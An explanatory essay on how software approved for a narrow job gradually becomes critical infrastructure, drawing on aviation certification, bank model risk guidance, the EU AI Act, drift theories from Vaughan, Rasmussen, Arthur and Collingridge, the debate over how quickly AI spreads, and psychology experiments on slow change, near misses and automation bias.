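# How narrowly approved software becomes critical infrastructure

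## What counts as drift from an approved use

Organizations usually approve software for a limited job. A bank clears a pricing model for one portfolio, or a ministry buys a chatbot to summarize letters from the public. Years later, the model may be setting the bank's trading limits, or the chatbot may be sorting benefit claims, although nobody examined either tool for that work. *Integration creep* is this gradual growth, in which a tool gains more uses, authority or dependents than its approvers considered. Some tools eventually become *load-bearing*, meaning that their failure or removal would stop an essential function because no working substitute is ready.

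The problem is older than AI, and most of the evidence on it comes from aircraft, banks and government computer systems. It matters for AI because several developers now promise to release their most capable models in stages, and each stage amounts to an approval for limited use.

### What an approval covers, and who gives it

An *approved use* is the purpose, setting and limits for which somebody tested, authorized or contracted a tool. A complete approval would specify what the tool is for, the conditions under which it works, how much it may decide without a person, who may use it and until when. Few approvals specify all of these, and what they omit depends a lot on who grants them.

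A certifier examines a product before anyone may operate it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, the certificate includes the operating limitations as well as the design. A pilot who exceeds those limitations has left the approved use, even if every part of the aircraft matches the approved design.

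Software used inside the US government needs approval from a security authorizer, a senior official who weighs the risk of operating the system and decides whether the organization will accept it. NIST (2021), the American standards agency, describes the procedure in a guide for federal bodies. The official cannot delegate the decision, and the system's owner cannot hold the role. The authorization carries terms and conditions. It runs for a fixed period (three years in a template from the IRS, the tax agency), unless the organization monitors the system continuously and schedules reviews instead of setting an end date.

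Banks have model validators, who check whether a quantitative model performs as expected and what it is fit for. Three US regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it puts suitable controls on the model. A bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider analyzing the new use further. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wants the same checks for a chatbot has to write its own rules.

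Often no such examiner exists, and the only approval is a contract or a supplier's terms of use. The EU's AI Act gives the supplier's statements legal weight. Its definition of intended purpose, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is the use that the provider intends, with its context and conditions, according to the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical case. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to screen job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, and somebody at a customer company does it anyway. That company has changed the tool's intended purpose, and it may have taken on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system without realizing it. (The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper's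 *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.)

Purpose is hardest to define for general-purpose AI. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) distinguishes three things the "intended purpose" of ChatGPT could mean: its core technical operation, the practical uses people find for it, and the social roles it comes to fill. According to the paper, a description of the technical operation is necessary but not enough to regulate the system's spread. An approval that describes only the technology does not limit how the system's uses and social roles expand.

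### Function creep and its relatives

*Function creep* is the older scholarly term for a system's gradual spread to purposes it was not introduced for. Hundreds of publications a year used the term before Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The proper activity is what the system ought to do, rather than what it is technically able to do. The change is transformative because it is a difference in kind, and imperceptible because it looks like more of the same. It is contestable because a difference in kind calls for a debate that has not yet happened. Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation by this missing debate.

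The driver's licence is a familiar example of drift. Schneier (2010), in *Security and Function Creep*, recalls that it began as proof that the holder could drive and had little security, since few people had reason to forge one. Then bars and liquor stores began taking it as proof of age, which gave teenagers a reason to forge it. Its security took decades to catch up, through photographs and tamper-resistant features.

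*Feature creep* is mostly a concern for project managers. TechTarget uses the term for features that people request after a software project has begun, which make the product itself bigger. Function creep needs no new features. *Mission creep* concerns an organization's goals. American newspapers began using the phrase in 1993 about the UN mission in Somalia, which started as humanitarian relief and came to include the pursuit of a warlord. A tool's uses and an organization's mission can expand together. In *Mobility, control and technology in border areas*, Dekkers (2019) studied Amigo-boras, a smart-camera system that the Dutch border force introduced in August 2012 to pick out vehicles for immigration checks. Since January 2016, the force has been able to use it for crime control as well.

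Kornweitz objects to the term "creep" in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, arguing that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is their normal operation. In his view, calling it an exception hides the question of who got to define the purpose in the first place. This criticism seems right for any definition that relies on a system having one true purpose, but it applies much less to a narrower inquiry into what a particular document permitted and what people did afterwards.

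### Four ways to outgrow an approval

In a hypothetical case, an electricity company approves a tool that forecasts the next day's demand. The approval allows five planners in one control room to use the forecasts as advice when scheduling power stations. It lasts two years, until a larger system arrives.

The company's traders notice that the forecasts are good and begin using them to buy power. That is a new purpose, and it changes which errors matter. A planner can accept a forecast that runs slightly high every evening, because spare capacity protects against shortages, but a trader who buys on the same forecast pays for the surplus every day.

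A tool can also drift while its purpose stays the same, by gaining authority over outcomes. At first a planner compares the forecast with her own estimate and writes the schedule herself. A year later she signs a schedule that the software has drafted. The year after that, the schedule goes out automatically unless she objects within ten minutes. Security researchers study a similar problem in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines "privilege creep" as a capability that remains available after the last step of the work that justified it, and measures it separately from permissions that no step ever required. The distinction is useful because excess authority from the start is a flaw in the approval itself, while privilege creep is drift from an approval that was sound.

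More people can come to depend on a tool without anyone changing it. The planners publish their daily schedule, as they always have. Maintenance crews start to plan around it, then a neighbouring grid operator does, then a factory that shifts its night work to the hours when electricity is cheap. The tool still has five users, who still use the forecast for scheduling, but a bad forecast now affects people who were never mentioned in the approval.

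Finally, the tool may stay in use longer than planned. The larger system meant to replace it is late, and then the company cancels it. In year seven the forecasting tool is still running, and the last planner who could do the job by hand has retired. This is the least dramatic of the four changes and possibly the most important, since the company can come to depend on a tool because no other way of doing the work is left.

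### A test for drift

These changes are easy to allege in hindsight, so a case needs three things before it counts as drift:

1. A documented limit, in a certificate, authorization, validation report, contract or published policy.
2. Documented growth, either past that limit or in dependence on the tool.
3. A review that did not keep pace, so that nobody with the power to refuse examined the tool for what it had become.

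The second part uses "either" because breach and dependence can occur separately. In the example, the traders broke a limit because the tool was approved for scheduling, but the factory broke none. Written limits apply to the tool and its operators, and seldom to people who plan their own work around its output. An auditor could find that the forecasting tool complies with every clause of its approval and still miss that half the region now relies on it.

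Existing rules handle growth in the number of dependents unevenly. NIST tells the authorizing official to weigh dependencies between systems and the importance of the mission they support. Its examples of events that might prompt another review include new threats, new mission requirements and significant changes to the system or its surroundings, but not new dependents, although an agency could set its own threshold for those. The AI Act's definition of a "substantial modification" requires a change to the AI system, and a system can gain dependents without changing. The Federal Reserve's guidance comes closest to covering such growth, because it rates a model partly by how much the bank's decisions rest on the output. It also suggests that a bank which sets a model aside as immaterial should keep watching for conditions that would make it material. Drift of this kind calls for a *fresh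 approval*, a new review required because a tool's purpose, authority or number of dependents has changed.

The limits on an approved use can also change. *Function Creep, Altered Affordances, and Safeguard Rollbacks* (Naarttijärvi, 2025) describes surveillance powers whose purpose stayed much the same while legislators weakened the safeguards, often on the grounds that the safeguards made the powers ineffective. A tool can look compliant at every date if it is always compared with the latest text, so the first part of the test needs the original document as well as the current one. Official permission for a wider use does not settle the third part either. Once the Dutch force was allowed to use its cameras against crime, the third part still depended on whether anybody had examined the system for that job.

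A case can meet all three parts and still have turned out well. Spread beyond a first use is often a benefit, and Dekkers considers reuse in general neither good nor bad in itself. The US military built GPS to position its own forces, but drivers, farmers and ambulance crews now navigate by it, and telephone networks set their clocks by its satellites. Few people would want the system confined to its first purpose. Its civilian users mostly broke no rule, because the US government opened the signals to them. But they came to depend on GPS, and so to need backups that nobody had reason to plan for its original military purpose.

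### Staged release as a kind of approval

*Staged release* means making an AI model available to successively wider groups, or with successively fewer restrictions. A developer might begin with outside testers, go on to selected companies and only then open the model to the public. A *deployment commitment* is a developer's published promise about the conditions under which it will release, restrict or withdraw a model. Many such promises appear in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls frontier AI safety frameworks. These typically take an if-then form, in which the developer promises to apply specified safety or security measures if a system reaches a predefined threshold. Both resemble the approvals above, except that the developer usually writes the limit, decides when to relax it and sells the product. And where a threshold measures what a model can do, a ministry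 can build ten more services on the same model without triggering it.

### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Organizational theory supplies mechanisms to look for, such as pressure to save money or keep a schedule, but a flexible enough theory will fit almost any history. Experimenters can isolate a cause, for instance by testing whether people check a tool less after a run of correct answers. But the experiments last hours or weeks, usually with volunteers who have little at stake, whereas drift in a bank may take ten years.

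Investigators of accidents and losses can obtain internal messages and question witnesses, and they often reconstruct the sequence of decisions almost day by day. But they also know the outcome, which makes early warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Procurement records show when an agency set a limit and when it granted each extension, but they contain much less about how staff used the tool in their ordinary work.

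A forced withdrawal is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether people critically depend on a tool, but such withdrawals are rare and each has its own politics. Surveys cover many organizations at once but miss any dependence that respondents don't know they have. Outages expose some of that hidden dependence, though only for the systems that broke and only while they were down. AI companies' published frameworks set out their promises, but only the release record can show what the companies did, and much of that record comes from the companies themselves.

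Inquiries also have a selection problem, because they open only after a failure. Suppose a hundred electricity companies buy the forecasting tool, sixty let its use spread, and three of those sixty suffer blackouts as a result. Inquiries will report on those three and find drift in each. Nobody will report on the fifty-seven companies where use spread without harm, or on the forty that kept to the original limits and might explain how to do it. A reader of the three reports would conclude that drift leads to blackouts, although in this example it did so at only one in twenty of the companies where use spread. With real tools, we usually don't know how many companies let use spread.

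Routine reporting does not reliably reveal when a product is used outside its approved limits. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2021), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the holder of an aircraft type certificate to report listed failures, such as fires and engine failures, to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. It exempts failures that the holder attributes to improper maintenance or use. The holder may therefore leave out failures caused by operating a product outside its limits, and these enter the record only if an operator or accident investigator reports them separately.

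## Why organizations let use outgrow approval

Hardly anyone decides to let a tool outgrow its approval. In the main theories, people make a series of reasonable choices and end up using the tool in a way nobody would have approved. Almost any accident can be explained this way in hindsight, so such a theory is useful only if someone can name an observation that would count against it.

### How the limit moves

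The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching space shuttles despite damage to the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, until a seal failure destroyed Challenger in 1986. She calls the process the *normalization of deviance*. *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) traces it to one early decision. The engineers had expected no damage to the seals, found some after a flight, analyzed it and judged it acceptable. That judgment became the precedent for the next flight, so slightly worse damage looked like a small step from what they had already accepted. By mid-1985 the seals were eroding on every flight, which reassured the engineers because the erosion matched their predictions.

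In Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, NASA's managers followed every launch rule, and the engineers who protested had recommended the earlier flights. The usual explanation at the time was that managers knew the danger and put the schedule first. If that were right, her theory would fail in the case she built it on. Vaughan replies that managers who thought the morning launch unsafe could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit. Her theory would also be weaker as a general explanation if review boards under similar pressure routinely returned to the original expectation and held to it.

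In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) recalls that her book on Challenger ended by predicting another accident. Columbia broke up in 2003, after years in which NASA had come to accept foam striking the shuttle during launch. A second shuttle accident was fairly easy to predict, so the stronger evidence for her analysis is that both accidents followed the same sequence, with NASA accepting a known flaw flight after flight.

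In studying the Challenger disaster, Vaughan found that developmental testing became impossible once NASA's leaders declared the shuttle program "operational" after its fourth flight. An organization can similarly lose the chance to ask basic questions about software when it renames a pilot project "production".

Vaughan's engineers kept reviewing and approving. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied a friendly-fire shootdown, describes a drift that needs no review. He calls it *practical drift*, which Princeton University Press, the publisher of his book *Friendly Fire*, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *The Anatomy of Drift*, from Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, summarizes the idea as headquarters writing a rule for everybody and local units then adapting it to make it practical where they work. People keep using the adapted version because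 it works, but the document stays the same, so an auditor who reads only the document will find nothing wrong.

Practical drift would be a poor general theory if practice moved toward written procedure about as often as away from it. Military aviation is one large field where practice did move toward procedure. *Not flying by the book* (Bohn, 2013) describes how it adopted standard procedures, although experienced pilots preferred to rely on their own skill and judgment. Many people died in the Second World War because adoption was slow, and all large military and civilian aviation organizations now use standard procedures. Wartime air forces saw the harm from improvised flying within months, which may be why they could bring practice into line. A bank that uses a pricing model beyond its approved purpose may not see the harm for ten years.

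In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why work drifts toward unsafe practice. He pictures people working within three boundaries, beyond which the organization goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push to keep the organization solvent, and workers look for ways to save effort. Within those limits, people constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Because the pressures to save money and effort favour cheaper or easier variations, the work as a whole migrates toward the boundary of safety.

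People often can't see this happening, because a well-designed system has several defences and breaching one of them has no visible effect. Whether someone can safely drop one defence also depends on which others remain. In the earlier example of the electricity company, planners check a forecasting tool against their own estimates. A planner who skips her estimate saves twenty minutes, and nothing happens. But the company's traders have started buying power on the same forecast, and neither she nor they know that her check was their only protection against a bad one.

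Rasmussen's model would be in doubt if budgets tightened and workloads rose for years, nobody pushed back on behalf of safety, and working practice still did not change. This is hard to check because people often discover the limit of safe practice only when they cross it. His evidence includes court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Because all four were disasters, the model is more useful as a list of things to look for than as an estimate of how often drift occurs.

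### Why it is hard to go back

An organization that notices the drift could return to the approved use, but the economist W. Brian Arthur worked out one reason it may not. In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two technologies compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes that technology slightly better for the next buyer, because experience accumulates and the design improves. Economists call this *increasing returns*.

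Let *a* and *b* be the value that a buyer who prefers A puts on each technology before anyone has adopted it, and let *r* be the improvement from each adoption. She chooses B anyway once

*r*(*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub>) > *a* − *b*,

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> count the earlier adopters. Suppose she values A by 10 more than B, and each adoption adds 0.1. If chance puts B more than 100 adopters ahead, B becomes the better choice even for her. From then on every buyer chooses B, and its lead can only grow. When the lead reaches 300, a government that wants her to choose A has to offer a subsidy of more than 20, and the price goes up with each further sale of B. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that the winning path is "not necessarily efficient" and hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies.

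Popularity can also make a technology worse. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. When this happens, Arthur's model produces a shared market without lock-in. So the theory would fail for a given tool if each new user made it slower or more expensive for the others, or if a modest discount on a rival drew many users away.

Arthur's model doesn't directly fit software inside an organization. His buyers never switch, since each keeps its machine until it wears out, so lock-in affects only those who choose later. An installed tool ties down the people who already have it, because they have trained staff to use it and connected other systems to it. The closest analogy is probably the railway gauge discussed in *Path Dependence*, an economic history encyclopedia entry. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting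 lines use it. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices strategically, which is rarely true of software.

David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes a problem of timing. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. Collingridge writes that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Organizations approve a tool at the early stage, when they have the most control over it but know the least about it.

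A pilot project produces evidence about a tool, but it also produces users, connections to other systems, and habits. Reviewers learn more from a two-year trial than from a two-month one, but they are less able to act on what they learn because the organization has come to rely on the tool. A trial helps only if reviewers gather evidence faster than the organization becomes dependent on the tool.

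Two kinds of case would count against Collingridge. If organizations often withdrew well-established technologies quickly and cheaply, late control would not be as slow and expensive as he thought. And if people knew about a harm early and still did nothing, something other than ignorance stopped them, probably somebody's interests. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge thought that earlier choices partly determine how difficult late control is. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones.

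### Seven pressures

These theories overlap a good deal, and together they suggest seven pressures on an organization that has approved a tool for limited use. None of the theorists gives this list, and some of the pressures have better support than others.

1. *Local gain with shared risk.* The person who extends a tool's use gets the benefit, while everyone who relies on the tool bears the risk. Rasmussen describes decision makers in separate departments of a ferry company, each saving money in its own area and unable to see the combined effect.
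2. *No approved alternative.* People have work to finish, and the approved way of doing it is missing, slow or out of reach. An unavailable procedure is one of the reasons the Flight Safety Foundation gives for aircraft mechanics departing from approved methods. Arthur's buyers face a milder version, since their old machine has worn out and they can't work without one.
3. *Switching cost.* Replacing the tool takes money, time, retraining and re-certification, and the bill grows with each new connection. Both Arthur and Collingridge predict this.
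4. *Trust bred by past success.* Each uneventful month seems to show that wider use is safe, even when the tool spent that month doing something else. This comes mostly from Vaughan.
5. *Responsibility divided among reviewers.* Several people each check a part, and nobody with the power to refuse looks at the whole. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book on a US health agency's patient safety site, lists knowledge scattered among secretive silos as one of her general causes.
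6. *Supplier revenue.* The seller earns more when use widens, so it has reason to make wider use easy and to resist tight limits. Rasmussen, drawing on tanker and ferry accidents, notes that ship owners influenced the classification societies, the bodies that set standards for ships and inspect them. Arthur's website at the Santa Fe Institute adds that a company which gets ahead "by chance or clever strategy" can lock in a market, and that gives sellers a motive to win early users even at a loss.
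7. *Urgency.* A deadline makes waiting for a review look more expensive than going without one. NASA's funding depended on keeping to its launch schedule, and Vaughan found that engineers could not interrupt flights to test why the boosters behaved as they did while the existing numbers said they were safe.

Supplier revenue has the least theoretical support, because Arthur's formal model leaves sellers out and Rasmussen mentions the ship owners only in passing, but it is the easiest to document, using contracts and price lists.

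Several of these seven pressures can look the same from outside, so an investigator who finds all of them in every case has probably not checked for each one. An agency that keeps an old tool for ten years may trust it, may be unable to afford a replacement, or may have nothing else it is allowed to use. The investigator can learn more when another tool becomes available that is approved, free and already connected to the agency's systems. Staff who still keep the old tool probably trust it, while staff who switch within weeks had probably stayed because of the cost or the lack of an alternative.

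### An illustration of shared risk

*Local gain with shared risk* is the least intuitive of the seven, because it can lead a group of careful, well-informed people to a bad result. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose each user of a tool gains one unit of benefit from it a year. The tool has a 0.01 probability of failing each year, and when it fails, all users turn to the same fallback, perhaps a small team that can still do the work by hand. The more users there are, the longer each one waits, so with *n* users, each loses 0.5*n* units per failure. The expected loss per user is therefore 0.01 × 0.5*n*, or 0.005*n* units a year.

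Someone deciding whether to join compares a gain of 1 with an expected loss of 0.005*n*, so joining is worthwhile until *n* nears 200. The group's total gain, *n* − 0.005*n*² a year, peaks much earlier, at *n* = 100.

| Users | Expected yearly gain per user | Expected yearly gain for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.25 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

The 101st user can expect to gain 0.495 a year, so joining makes sense for her. But she also makes the fallback more crowded, which lowers the expected gain of each of the other 100 users by 0.005, or 0.5 in total. The group ends up 0.005 worse off, and each later user reduces its total gain by more than she did. At 200 users the tool's expected benefit is zero, even though in most years it works perfectly and everyone is pleased with it.

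Past success makes this worse. About 90% of groups would go ten years without a failure. If users conclude from such a record that the tool fails only once in 500 years, they will keep joining until there are 1,000 of them, and the group will lose 4,000 a year on average without knowing it.

A bigger fallback doesn't help the group if people keep joining until the gain is gone. If its capacity doubles, so that each user loses 0.25*n* in a failure, the group could gain 100 a year by stopping at 200 users. But people benefit from joining until there are 400, when the group's gain is zero again. Rasmussen warned about this kind of compensation, in which people use up a wider safety margin. In this example, it works better to keep the original fallback and charge each user 0.5 a year. Each newcomer then pays roughly the loss she causes the others, and joining stops near 100 users.

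The result assumes that users share a fallback and that each decides separately whether to join. An investigator can check both assumptions. A user with her own backup doesn't make anyone else worse off by joining, and a single ministry that chose for all its offices, and knew the numbers, would stop at 100. This pressure should therefore be weaker inside one well-run organization than among companies that depend on the same supplier.

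### The case that AI spreads slowly

Despite all this, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is not spreading quickly into hospitals, courts and power stations. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products, deciding to use them, and making the wider changes in work and law that let use spread. Each step has its own speed limit, and they think the limits are strictest where mistakes do the most harm.

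Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in high-consequence tasks. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications in which organizations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these applications use simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none use the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason for the slow adoption, because testers can't anticipate every condition in which a complex model will have to work. Regulators also enforce some of the limits on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow adoption will remain the norm in these tasks, but they leave military AI out of that prediction.

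They also have an answer to *local gain with shared risk*. They write that companies in industries from steamboats to meatpacking have often raced to cut corners on safety because they could push the costs onto others. The races stopped once regulators made the companies bear those costs. In the illustration above, the yearly charge plays this role.

The evidence on the 50 applications is good, but it concerns only the spread of complex methods. The simple tools did spread, into decisions with serious consequences for the people concerned. An organization can come to depend on a regression model from the 1990s just as it can on a chatbot. The essay also gives the example of a sepsis predictor from Epic, a maker of medical records software, which looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The failure shows why caution is sensible, but also that hospitals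 were already using the tool when its weakness was discovered. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that a rule requiring human approval of every AI decision will usually end with "the human acting as a rubber stamp" or lose out to a less safe competitor. The planners' forecasting tool gained authority in much the same way.

In September 2025 they answered critics in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that much of the talk about rapid adoption confuses access to AI with use of it. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They also conceded that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper they have since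 helped write, which proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. In their argument, this lag is one of the things that slow adoption, and it would slow adoption less if reliability caught up.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mostly accept that change may start slowly but dispute what follows from that. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which developers build superintelligence largely inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress needs repeated feedback from real use, so slow adoption also slows the technology. If laboratories could do without that feedback, slow adoption would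 slow progress much less.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effect on jobs has been slow but is much more worried about its dangers, in part because even developers don't know what new abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they limit their argument about slow diffusion to the labour market. Their case on misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organization to adopt anything. Similarly, an employee who means no harm can paste a benefit claim into a chatbot without waiting for her organization to adopt one.

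### Observations that would decide between the views

Slow adoption and drift are compatible. A hospital may take eight years to adopt an AI tool and then let its use spread within eighteen months. National adoption figures can't show whether drift follows adoption, since they mostly count the organizations that have adopted a tool.

The most useful evidence would come from following tools after approval. A researcher could take a hundred AI tools that hospitals and banks approved for narrow jobs and compare each tool's approved scope with its usage logs two and five years later. The results would support Narayanan and Kapoor's picture if most tools had stayed within their limits or gone through a fresh approval before their use widened. If many note-taking tools had begun to suggest treatments and nobody had reviewed the change, slow adoption would have given little protection against drift.

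The survey of doctors is a simpler test of the speed limits. If the share who consult a chatbot about diagnoses keeps rising by about a percentage point a year while the models improve quickly, that would strongly support the limits. A jump to half of all doctors within two or three years would be hard to reconcile with them, unless the doctors used chatbots only to catch their own errors, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider sensible.

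Comparing consequential work under a strong regulator with similar unregulated work would also help. If AI adoption is slow in both, the cause is probably that organizations are hard to change, which would also slow drift beyond approved uses. If adoption is slow only under the regulator, the slow pace depends on rules that legislators can relax, and on whether anybody applies those rules again after the first approval.

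## What experiments show about gradual change and reliance

Psychologists have tested some of the smaller claims behind theories of drift, including that reviewers miss slow changes, that people mistake luck for safety, and that they trust automated advice too much. The experiment on slow change once seemed the neatest, but one of its two authors no longer believes the result.

### Reviewers and slow change

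Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had participants act as auditors. In each round, participants saw a picture of a jar of pennies with an estimate of its contents. They either rejected the estimate or signed to declare that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. The jars always held about $10. Half of the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From round 11 to round 16, both groups judged the same inflated figures.

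In all four studies, people approved more of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise:

| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of each estimate approved | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of each estimate approved | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentive | 73 | Share of each estimate approved | 56% | 32% |
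| 3, without incentive | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 per correct judgment | 19% | 3% |

An approver in the first study earned 4% of whatever she approved, or 56 cents on a $14 estimate, and faced a one-in-ten chance of a $5 penalty, which costs 50 cents on average. Even someone who saw through the estimate would therefore gain about six cents on average by signing. In the third study, paying people to approve had about as large an effect as raising the estimates slowly. If that finding held up, it would support two of the seven pressures, *trust bred by past success* and, where a reviewer shares in the seller's income, *supplier revenue*. The paper also mentions divided responsibility, since approvers knew that someone else might check their work, but the experiments did not vary that check.

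Gino and Bazerman's paper has not held up well. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, Bazerman states that Gino took part in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he never had the raw data. He later joined a direct replication of one of the studies, which did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on their blog Data Colada, reported evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-authored. Gino maintains her innocence, as Bazerman notes in his book *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025).

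One result from the first study is also puzzling. Only 26% of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11, although nothing unusual happened to the group that round and the estimate rose only from $13.59 to $14.02. One round later, 61% approved an almost identical estimate. The paper suggests that people may grow less sensitive to repeated violations, but this group had already seen nine rounds of inflation.

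A different team studied people's own cheating. Participants cheated at double the rate when the opportunities began small and grew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. These participants resemble the traders in the electricity company, who extend a tool's use, more than the official who approved it. The resemblance is still weak, because most people who widen a tool's use think they are doing their jobs. Case histories such as Vaughan's remain the best evidence that reviewers fail to notice slow change.

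### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which only chance prevented a failure. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat such an event as a warning or as a success. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Students rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and so did NASA employees and contractors. Ratings were clearly different only when the mission failed.

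In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members saw the same odds as everyone else but felt the danger was smaller.

Some of this could be sensible, since a clean record is evidence of reliability, though weak evidence when failures are rare. Suppose a tool fails in either 1% or 5% of years, and an official thinks the two rates equally likely. The chance of five clean years is about 95% at the lower rate and 77% at the higher one. Five clean years should therefore raise her confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only 55%.

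These experiments are the most direct evidence for *trust bred by past success*. They are also relevant to *local gain with shared risk*, because superiors may judge a manager who extends a tool's use and gets lucky as favorably as one who was careful.

How people describe a near miss seems to strongly affect how they respond to it. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes a later paper in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a planner at the electricity company catches a bad forecast an hour before the traders use it to buy power. The company can record that its checks worked, or that it nearly bought the wrong amount. Both are true, but the second record is more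 likely to prompt a review.

### Paying more for a bad choice

People also persist with choices that have gone badly. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play a manager allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first choice themselves, while others took over from a predecessor who had made it. All learned how the chosen division had performed, then split a second sum between the two. Students gave the chosen division the most when it had done badly and they had picked it themselves. Psychologists call this *escalation of commitment*.

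Attempts to replicate Staw's specific claim, that responsibility for the first choice drives the effect, have had mixed results. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a failed attempt by Białek and colleagues in 2021 and a mixed one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt in 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a study with plans registered in advance, found partial support. The broader idea has stronger support. In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time.

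Escalation is easy to confuse with *switching cost*. Suppose a bank has spent $8 million on a risk model, and a replacement would cost $3 million and prevent $5 million in losses. The bank should replace the model. The $3 million is a switching cost and a proper reason to hesitate. The manager who approved the original $8 million may feel that it is a reason too, but that money is gone either way. Staw's students could move their money to the other division for free, so a switching cost can't explain any reluctance they showed, and would add to it where one exists.

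Anyone designing a review needs to know whether managers are influenced more by responsibility for the first decision or by the money already spent. If they mainly defend their own decisions, the bank can give each renewal to someone who had no part in the first approval. If past spending influences them more, the new reviewer will see the same accounts and may make the same mistake. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (1989), tested separating the first decision from later ones in a working organization, because most earlier research had used students. They found conditional support for this remedy but none for another recommended one, reducing the risk that the project fails.

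### Following automated advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good automated advice in favour of one's own judgment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. They ran the survey in 2022, before chatbots were common, so it is mostly useful as a baseline.

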